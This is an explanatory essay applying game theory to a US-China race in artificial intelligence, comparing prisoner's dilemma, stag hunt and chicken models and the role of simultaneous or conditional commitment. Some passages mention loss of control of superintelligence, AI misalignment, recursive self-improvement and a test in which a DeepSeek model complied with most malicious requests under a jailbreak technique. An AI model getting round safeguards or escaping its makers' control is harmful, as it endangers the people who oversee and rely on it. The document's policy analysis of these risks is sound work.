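# Simultaneous commitment between leading powers: when it can stabilise a race and when it cannot

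## The claim and the terms it uses

In the study of international politics, a race is a contest in which each state gains from being ahead, but moving faster raises the cost or the danger for both. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons, and many analysts now describe American and Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. Two states in a race may both think they would be better off going slower. The puzzle is why they keep going, and what would allow them to slow down.

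A common claim is that the leading powers in a race, meaning the two states whose choices largely set its pace, can only slow down together. Each would accept a slower race, but neither dares to slow down alone because the other could use the time to pull ahead. They must therefore commit at the same moment, so that neither is exposed. The argument is strongest when it assumes no goodwill, because even states that care only for themselves would sign as long as the commitment actually bound the other side.

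Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) state the claim briefly in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their account, the United States and China could end up in a situation where "neither can change its strategy without losing out", though both would gain from changing together. Similarly, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that every company and every country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate change of pace. Amodei (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sets out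 a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with coordination with authoritarian governments as the last step. The think tank Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, urged both governments to take up the subject in their September talks.

Opponents of a pause also think slowing down alone is dangerous, but they disagree with its supporters about whether a commitment can remove that danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the opponents' argument that a joint pause is unfeasible because, although both states might gain from it, each would do better still by carrying on.

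### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, here two states, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff measures how much the player values that result, all things considered. In the basic game, each state can restrain itself or race. Authors define restraint differently. Abraham and colleagues mean development at an ordinary speed, without cutting back on measures against risk. Roussel and colleagues mean a full pause, while Amodei expressly does not want to halt the training of models.

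Two choices on each side make four combinations, and so four payoffs for each state:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | C (joint restraint) | S (restraining alone) |
| **The state races** | T (racing alone) | R (joint racing) |

Political scientists often write T, C, R and S as DC, CC, DD and CD, with C for "cooperate" and D for "defect".

Officials reason this way without using the letters. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reckoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built (T) and would be much worse off if only Russia built (S). If both built (R), Britain would have spent a good deal of money and otherwise be where it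 was before. Nicholson favoured building. The memorandum omits the case in which neither country builds (C), and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own reckoning, Britain would have been better off under C than under R, because it would have saved the cost of the railway.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who favour different coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other one. The concept identifies outcomes that would last once the players reached them, but it does not predict which one they will reach. An equilibrium can also be bad for both players.

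### Five premises

For the claim to go through, five things have to be true.

1. Both states prefer joint restraint to joint racing (C > R). Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls the contrary case Deadlock: if even one state would rather have the arms race than the arms control, the two have nothing to coordinate on. Oye also passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, that anyone who observes a conflict should suspect Deadlock before puzzling over why the parties missed a shared interest.

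2. Each state does worse by restraining alone than by racing too (R > S). If this were false, a state that expected its rival to race would do better to slow down anyway. Some policies are like that. Oye gives the example of the pure economic liberal, who thinks open markets best for a country whatever its trading partners do and so has no need of a trade agreement.

3. The two states control the race. Roussel and colleagues, who write about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields), defend a game with only two players on the ground that the necessary computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. Abraham and colleagues assume in addition that governments steer their companies. They list private firms and further states among the things their model leaves out.

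4. Each state can tell whether the other is complying. The means of doing so go by the name of verification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a post in which Anthropic wanted AI developers to be able to check that rivals had really stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor was using the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Such a secret or sudden return to racing is a breakout. Roussel and colleagues concede that a pause could serve both states' interests and still fail for want of verification.

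5. A breach can be answered in time. Detecting a breakout is of little use if the cheat's lead is already decisive. The time in which an answer still matters is the response window. Jervis observes that states with a margin of time and error need not act at the first, ambiguous sign of a threat.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The premises about what the states want imply that C > R > S. They imply nothing about where T ranks, and T's rank determines which game the states are playing.

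If T is the highest payoff, the order is T > C > R > S and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the story, police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect therefore does better by talking, whether the other stays silent (T > C) or talks (R > S). Likewise, each side in a race does better by racing, whatever the other side does.

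If joint restraint ranks above racing alone, so that C > T ≥ R > S, the game is a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats lightly and the rest go hungry. A hunter therefore leaves only if he fears that another will. Likewise, a state with these payoffs restrains itself if it is sufficiently sure that its rival will too.

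Chicken has the order T > C > S > R. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves they crash, so each wants to drive on only if the other gives way. The premise that restraining alone is worse than racing too fails in chicken, because S ranks above R. Jervis points out that the game shifts to chicken once mutual defection becomes bad enough to be the last choice of both sides. "Neither dares to slow down alone" is then no longer a fair description, because each power would slow down if it were certain that the other would not. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will stand firm.

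Writers on AI often describe the race by naming a game. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called the AI companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Such a label is a claim about payoffs, so it needs evidence about payoffs. Axios's reasons are that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together and that whoever slows down alone risks defeat. These reasons support C > R and R > S, but both inequalities also hold in a stag hunt. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma means also claiming that each side would rather win alone than live with joint restraint, which needs its own argument.

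### Three meanings of "simultaneous"

Two barbers on the same street both open on Sundays. Hardly anyone gets an extra haircut as a result, so both would rather take the day off, but neither wants to close while the other stays open and takes the customers.

Suppose each barber has to tell the staff by Friday whether to come in on Sunday, and neither learns what the other has decided. Even if one decides on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, neither can react to the other. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous because each side chooses without having seen the other's choice. Abraham and colleagues use the word in this sense when they have two countries decide simultaneously.

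Suppose the barbers share a landlord, who offers to write Sunday closing into both leases. One signs in January. The other reads the signed lease and signs in February, and both leases take effect on 1 March. The second barber knows what the first chose before deciding, but their obligations start together. Fortune (2026) described AI companies as wanting a similar arrangement from government, a verifiable slowdown that holds every company to the same rules at the same time.

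A joint start does not make either lease depend on the other. If one barber breaks the rule in April, the other must still stay shut on Sundays. A conditional commitment creates that dependence, because each barber gives the landlord a binding promise to close if, and only if, the other does. The promises need not take effect on the same date. Their terms could have one barber close from April and the other from May. Jervis describes the wish behind such an arrangement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would give up the power to defect if the others were similarly restrained, but wants to keep it if they are not.

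Of the three meanings, simultaneous choice is part of the barbers' problem, because Friday's decision is hard when each must make it without knowing what the other has chosen. People who call on two powers to commit simultaneously generally mean a joint start, conditional promises, or both. For the barbers, both of these devices depend on a landlord who can enforce their leases, and two states have no comparable authority above them.

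### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the absence of any authority above states anarchy. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) gave the name "security dilemma" to what follows from it. Groups with no higher power over them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes other groups less secure, those groups prepare for the worst too, and a "vicious circle" sets in.

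Jervis put the point more narrowly, saying that many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. In private life, people can usually protect themselves without this effect, as when a householder puts bars on the windows. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy threatened every state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges this half correct. The German navy was indeed meant for use against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own navy posed to German trade and colonies.

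The security dilemma shows how a state can be afraid to restrain alone even when its rival wants nothing from it. A low payoff for restraining alone (S) is enough to cause this fear. Jervis distinguishes this defensive incentive to defect from the offensive one, which comes from a high payoff for racing while the rival restrains (T). The prisoner's dilemma contains both incentives, while the stag hunt contains only the defensive one, since a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would not want to race.

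S is lower for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by then. Jervis notes that a state that can tolerate the loss from being exploited can wait to see what the other does before it moves, in which case the two sides are no longer choosing simultaneously.

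### Build-ups and races with a finishing line

These accounts grew out of the study of armies, fleets and missiles. Such build-ups are open-ended, because no single ship ends the contest and a state that falls behind one year can build more ships the next. The parties also have time to cooperate in small steps. Jervis thought cooperation more likely when states break one large transaction into a series of small ones, because a single defection then does the victim little harm and gains the cheat little compared with continued cooperation.

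Other races have a finishing line. Abraham and colleagues treat the race to AGI as one of these. Two countries invest round after round, each round carries some chance that AGI arrives, and "Once AGI is developed, the game ends." In a build-up, the response window depends on how fast a state can rebuild, but here it closes for good once either country develops AGI, because the loser has no further round in which to respond.

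How decisive it is to finish first depends on assumptions about the technology. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI, but they give the other country a positive payoff as the technology spreads. They acknowledge that a different model could include the possibility that AGI never arrives. Roussel and colleagues make the winner's advantage a variable that runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

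States in a race may not know which kind of race they are in. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents felt the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates, whom Jervis quotes, believed that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

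## How the payoffs decide whether joint restraint can last

The two camps in the hydrogen bomb debate disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. The answer determines which game two powers are playing, and so what a commitment between them would have to achieve. A race with invented numbers makes this easier to see.

Suppose that a state racing alone gets 10, provided no catastrophe follows. Joint restraint pays each state 6, joint racing pays each 5, and a state that restrains alone gets 1. A catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. It happens with probability p1 if one state races and p2 if both do, and it never happens if both restrain. Each payoff has to be multiplied by the chance of escaping catastrophe:

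- T = 10 × (1 − p1)
- C = 6
- R = 5 × (1 − p2)
- S = 1 × (1 − p1)

Changing only the two probabilities produces all three games.

| p1 | p2 | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Chicken |

In the first row, racing has the higher payoff whether the rival holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (3 rather than 0.8). In the second, racing alone gives an even chance of 10 or nothing, for an expected payoff of 5, which is less than the certain 6 from joint restraint. In the third, the chance of disaster is only one in five if one state races, but disaster is almost certain if both do, so a state that expects its rival to race would rather hold back.

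A state is tempted to leave joint restraint when the danger from one racer, p1, is below 0.4, because T then exceeds C. If the other state races, it prefers racing to giving way when the danger from two racers, p2, is below 0.8 + 0.2 × p1, because R then exceeds S. When both probabilities are above these limits, as when p1 is 0.5 and p2 is 0.95, each state restrains itself whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, likewise claims only that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma when the payoff conditions for one hold.

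In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a state that trusts its rival completely still gains 2 by breaking away from joint restraint. Starting together does not remove that gain, so the agreement would need a penalty of more than 2 for a breach. In the stag hunt, a state that breaks away loses 1. Joint restraint then needs no penalty, but each state has to believe that the other will hold back too.

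### The trust threshold

How strongly must it believe this? Say a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. It expects qC + (1 − q)S if it restrains and qT + (1 − q)R if it races. Restraint is better when q(C − T) is greater than (1 − q)(R − S), which means that q has to exceed

q* = (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

With the stag hunt numbers, this threshold is 1.5 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.6. A state that thinks its rival is 55% likely to show restraint will race, even though it prefers joint restraint to every other outcome.

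Joint racing therefore remains an equilibrium. Both states know that they would get 6 each instead of 2 if both held back, but a state that slows down while the other keeps racing drops from 2 to 0.5. Suspecting that the other lacks the confidence to hold back is enough to keep a state racing, even if it does not suspect the other of wanting to win.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if everyone does better in it than in any other. Joint restraint is payoff-dominant here. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two choices, the safer choice is the one with the higher average payoff if the rival is equally likely to choose either. Restraint then has an average payoff of 3.25 and racing 3.5, so joint racing is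 risk-dominant, as it is whenever q* is above one half.

Risk dominance shows why it can not be enough for two governments to agree that restraint would be better. With p1 at 0.5, the danger from joint racing has to rise from 0.6 to above 0.7 before restraint also becomes the safer choice. Restraint is much harder to sustain near the border with the prisoner's dilemma. At (0.41, 0.5), the game is technically a stag hunt, but each state must be 95% sure that the other will show restraint, so an agreement would need almost as much policing as one in a prisoner's dilemma.

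### The RAND model, once and over time

Abraham and colleagues build their game from four quantities. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at the baseline speed comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Any acceleration, by one country or by both, lowers each country's payoff by the same amount, c.

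Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost c, and a stag hunt, which is a type of coordination game, if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 gives a stag hunt. The trust threshold in the stag hunt is the gain divided by c, or two thirds when c = 3. Restraint becomes risk-dominant once c is more than twice the gain.

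Joint acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however large c becomes. A country whose rival is accelerating bears the cost anyway, so it may as well improve its chance of coming first. For much the same reason, the model almost never produces a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues could produce one only with assumptions they call generally unrealistic, such as slower development making a country more likely to win and a higher payoff for coming second. Chicken appears in the numerical race because two racers are far more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work.

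Their second version runs over many rounds. In each round there is some chance, call it n, that AGI does not arrive, and both countries then collect an interim return from their work so far. If each country fixes its speed at the outset, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − n) / n) × (gain − c) < interim return under joint restraint − interim return from accelerating alone.

With a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If n is 0.9, joint restraint still holds as long as the restrained country earns at least about 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If n is 0.5, the difference must be more than 1. This condition is hard to meet for a commercial technology, because a country with better products would normally earn more in the meantime.

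Countries can relax the condition by reacting to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If n is close enough to 1, cooperation can last whenever joint restraint brings higher interim returns than joint acceleration. This requirement is more plausible, because two countries that both accelerate may spend heavily without changing which one is ahead. But the threat deters little if AGI may well arrive before anyone can carry it out. It also fails if both countries know in advance which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

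*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Three extensions to the model make the competition worse: "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. The last extension adds cumulative risks to the payoffs, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and proliferation, and only then could conditions for cooperation arise.

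Both RAND papers thus trace cooperation to shared danger, but they differ on the effect of repeated interaction. In Abraham and colleagues' paper, it lets states make threats that support restraint, while in Root's model it intensifies the rivalry. More rounds give states more chances both to punish a breach and to attack, so the prospect of dealing with each other for years is by itself a weak reason for optimism.

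### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Much of the disagreement over which game fits AI comes from different assumptions about how risks combine. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, isolates this issue in a simple model where two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. Starting gives the player who starts a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players.

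Suppose first that the damages add up, so two such processes do damage of 2r. If r is below one half, both players gain if both start. If r is between one half and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If r is above 1, starting harms even the player who starts, so neither does. No value of r makes the game a stag hunt.

The risks from the two processes might instead not add up at all. Perhaps processes of this kind either always end humanity or never do, and nobody knows which, so starting a second one adds no danger. If r is below 1, both players again gain from both starting. If r is above 1, the game is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1/r. This time no value of r gives a prisoner's dilemma. Two analysts could therefore agree on the benefits and on the damage from one racer, but disagree about which game the players face because they disagree about how much danger a second racer adds.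 Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes.

Conitzer illustrates how odd the bad equilibrium is with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, because the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Conitzer calls the situation "crazy" and asks how anyone would get into it. The best answer is habit. Both tenants used to light tiny candles, and each still expects the other to light candles even though the shops now have only very large ones. On this view, AI developers race because they have always raced, and a clear red line could change what each expects of the other.

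Tan (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models a race already under way in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower alike, so that harm cancels out when a state compares leading with following. States therefore deploy AGI even when they expect a net loss. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

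Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, in which countries choose before the race begins. The two results are compatible, because joint acceleration is an equilibrium in the RAND model however large the shared harm, and Tan describes what states do once they are in such an equilibrium. More danger makes restraint more attractive to states that expect restraint, but states that expect each other to race will still race. Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that a follower who holds back makes nobody safer. Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making whoever deploys an unsafe system privately liable or by sharing the prize.

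Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that enough danger can stop racing from being an equilibrium. They model two firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and it grows with the gap. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and a paced advance are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. More patient firms and faster safety research also favour pacing.

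Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from Tan's because of what happens after one side slows down. In their model, a firm that pauses leaves its rival alone in front. The rival's own speed then determines the danger for both, so the rival has a reason to stop too. This requires each firm to see and respond to what the other does, and the firms become harder to restrain if they can build capabilities in secret before deploying them. It also helps that the follower keeps earning profits, since pausing would be a much worse idea in a race that ruined the follower.

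### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The paper assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. It derives three dangers from these premises.

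The first risk is war. If superintelligence would cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A state could avoid an attack if the rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think that would be nearly impossible for one of this size. Or the rival might hold back because it hoped to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

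The second danger is loss of control. A system that can overpower every army and every other AI system must have improved extremely fast, which leaves little time to develop ways to control it. The third is concentration of power, since whoever controlled such a system could also overpower the institutions of their own country. All three dangers lower T and R. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would restrain itself if it expected the other to do the same, and that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

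The paper's printed payoff table has the two middle payoffs reversed, giving 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone. With those numbers, cooperation would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Swapping them gives the game the paper describes in words. This corrected game has a trust threshold of only one ninth, far below those of the other stag hunts.

| Stag hunt | T | C | R | S | q* |
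|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical race, p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Abraham and colleagues, A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25, c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Conitzer, damages do not add up, r = 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.67 |
| Katzke and Futerman, middle payoffs swapped | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The table shows that a "stag hunt" can be anything from an easy problem to a nearly hopeless one. It cannot be used to estimate how much trust the United States and China need, because none of its numbers are measurements.

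An example in *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that joint restraint can be hard to sustain. In it, the United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead. Given the 10% risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

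The stag hunt also depends heavily on the premise that states want survival rather than supremacy. A decisive advantage raises both the danger of racing and the prize. A state that wants only to be safe would gain little more from the prize than from joint restraint, so even a modest danger puts C above T. A state that values dominance for its own sake may still prefer to race. Katzke and Futerman borrow the premise from their opponents rather than argue for it, so their paper is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race purely for defence but a weaker one to anyone who wants to win. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so their optimism would not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma.

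### How large and how lasting the prize is

The model of Roussel and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the prize matters. It assumes that a racing state which wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, the model gives a stag hunt when losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses regardless of what the other does.

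If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower limit drops to about 0.8 and the upper one to 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty instead gives limits of about 0.8 and 2.2. States need less fear of catastrophe to join a pause if they doubt that they can win or that winning is worth so much.

The prize may not be that large. According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage would require a jump in military capability that is sudden, since other states could otherwise keep pace, and that can defeat nuclear retaliation. A technology that spreads gradually through the economy, as in the Industrial Revolution, would probably not provide one. Tan, by contrast, assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing.

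Leads so far appear to be short. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that urges the United States to stay ahead of China, estimated in May that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributed the small gap partly to Chinese laboratories getting around export controls on chips and copying the outputs of American models. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it implies a finishing line after which one side has won for good.

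However, the same paper predicts that the advantage will grow. More chips allow more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors. If that feedback is strong, past leads are a poor guide to future ones. The value of winning then depends on something that has not happened yet, and two governments can honestly disagree about it.

The United States and China may not want the same thing. The think tank CNAS (2026) treats it as an open question whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI as opposed to the wide use of less capable systems. Abraham and colleagues likewise cite evidence that the United States may care more about frontier models and China more about adoption. If China mainly wanted adoption, it would gain less from coming first. American planners who assumed otherwise would be preparing for a prisoner's dilemma when only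 their own side had the payoffs of one.

### How likely catastrophe is, and whether governments perceive it

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These estimates are opinions about something without precedent, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty.

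In the numerical race, a 15% risk from a lone racer gives T = 8.5, well above the C = 6 for joint restraint. The surveys' probabilities alone therefore suggest that a state would rather race. But the numerical race sets catastrophe at 0, only slightly worse than the 1 a state gets by being left behind, and extinction is presumably worse than that. At a 15% risk, T falls below C once catastrophe is worth less than about −17. Even if a government accepts the experts' probability, its choice can depend on how much worse it thinks extinction is than defeat.

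Governments also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think that perception is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which had over 30,000 signatories, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the national AI safety institutes that followed. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support in September 2026 for Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

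This is good evidence that concern has spread but much weaker evidence about payoffs, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still believe that losing is worse. Abraham and colleagues point to the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, whose title begins *Winning the Race*. Their model also requires the two governments to share an assessment of the risk. Concern in Washington does little for joint restraint if Beijing does not share it, or if Washington cannot tell whether Beijing does.

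A serious accident might convince both states that the race is too dangerous. Tan expects such "warning shots" to fail, because the winner would still take everything. In the numerical example, an accident that raised the perceived risk from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.6) would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But each state would keep racing until it had reason to believe that the other was about to stop.

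### The case for racing

The simplest argument for racing is that the danger is small, in which case racing may be better for both states and there is no dilemma to solve. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always develop safely each collect 59 points on average. Two who always develop unsafely each collect 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a final disaster. Safe play is better for the pair only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. With these payoffs, someone who puts the risk at 2% has no reason to want a treaty, even one with reliable inspections.

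A second argument is that the danger is real but depends on who is in front. Anthropic fears that a Chinese lead would allow automated repression on an enormous scale, which makes restraining alone (S) a very bad outcome. It also thinks Chinese laboratories take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations in 2025. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and the test measures misuse more than loss of control. Still, if the more careful state can win by racing, its entry may make the world safer, and p2 would then be lower than p1, a possibility excluded by assumption in most models of the race.

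Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. A neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without proper testing, while a large lead would leave time for caution and, in Anthropic's view, improve the prospects of safety talks with China. But Katzke and Futerman's argument about war fully applies here. The larger and more decisive the lead looks, the stronger the other side's reason to attack while it still can.

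A common objection to a pause concerns an American moratorium that China does not join. Supporters of joint restraint do not want that either, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

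Waiting may also be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the case that faster AGI development could enhance strategic stability. Contributors disagree about whether the greater danger is the race or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how close the other is. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, joint restraint prolongs it. Suppose restraint carries a 20% risk of catastrophe in the numerical stag hunt. C then falls from 6 to 4.8, just below the 5 for racing alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains a similar risk, since capabilities that have already outrun safety research stay dangerous during a pause. The pause is still worthwhile in their model because safety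 research keeps advancing until it catches up.

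## Simultaneous, sequential and conditional commitments

Suppose two states both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. According to the claim, they must then commit at the same moment. One way to test how much the timing matters is to have one state make an irreversible choice first, in full view of the other, and check whether the outcome gets worse.

### When one state moves first

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They start with the last decision and work out how the second state would reply to each possible first move. The first state then picks the move that leaves it best off after the reply. The method assumes that each state knows the other's payoffs. For the three versions of the numerical race, it gives these results:

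| Game | Reply to restraint | Reply to racing | Best first move | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Restrain (6 beats 5) | Race (2 beats 0.5) | Restrain | 6, 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race (8 beats 6) | Race (3 beats 0.8) | Race | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | Race (8 beats 6) | Restrain (0.8 beats 0.5) | Race | 8, 0.8 |

In the stag hunt, moving in sequence solves the problem. The second state sees that its rival has held back, so it holds back too.

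In the prisoner's dilemma, the second state races whatever it has seen the first state do. The first state would therefore get 0.8 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it races too, and the outcome is the same as if both had chosen simultaneously.

In a game of chicken, going first is an advantage. A state that visibly cannot stop leaves its rival to choose between giving way and near-certain disaster. Each state therefore wants to lock itself in before the other does, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If both lock themselves in at once, neither can give way, and disaster is nearly certain.

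Having both states choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, solves none of the three games. It leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged. In the stag hunt it creates the difficulty, because each state then has to be 60% sure that the other will show restraint. In chicken it removes the advantage of going first, but if neither state has any reason to expect the other to give way, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each choosing at random and showing restraint about 13% of the time. Both then race about three times in four, and each can expect a payoff of only about 1.5.

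The state that moves first in a stag hunt still takes a risk if it may have misread its rival. By restraining, it gets 6 if the rival follows and 0.5 if the rival exploits it. By racing, it gets 2, because the rival will see this and race too. Restraint is therefore the better first move if the chance that the rival will follow exceeds 1.5 / 5.5, or about 27%. When neither state can see the other's choice, the threshold rises to 60%, because a state that races might catch its rival holding back and collect 5. For two states with these payoffs, going first takes less trust than moving simultaneously, so "only together" is bad advice.

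### Second movers in the laboratory

Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the first mover's choice was the most important influence on whether people cooperated, although backward induction predicts that the second mover will ignore it. Their subjects, in Britain and the United States, played the game ten times, with a new partner each time. Cooperation declined with repetition, and second movers reciprocated less when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was doubled, which made reciprocating cost more. But as Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) point out in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, mutual cooperation then no longer gave the pair its highest combined earnings, so the treatment changed more than the cost of reciprocating.

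Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, asked 96 students in Zürich what they would do in each position. As first movers, 56% cooperated. As second movers, 47% cooperated if the first mover had cooperated, and 16% if the first mover had defected. The students' average predictions of these second-mover rates were close, at 49% and 20%.

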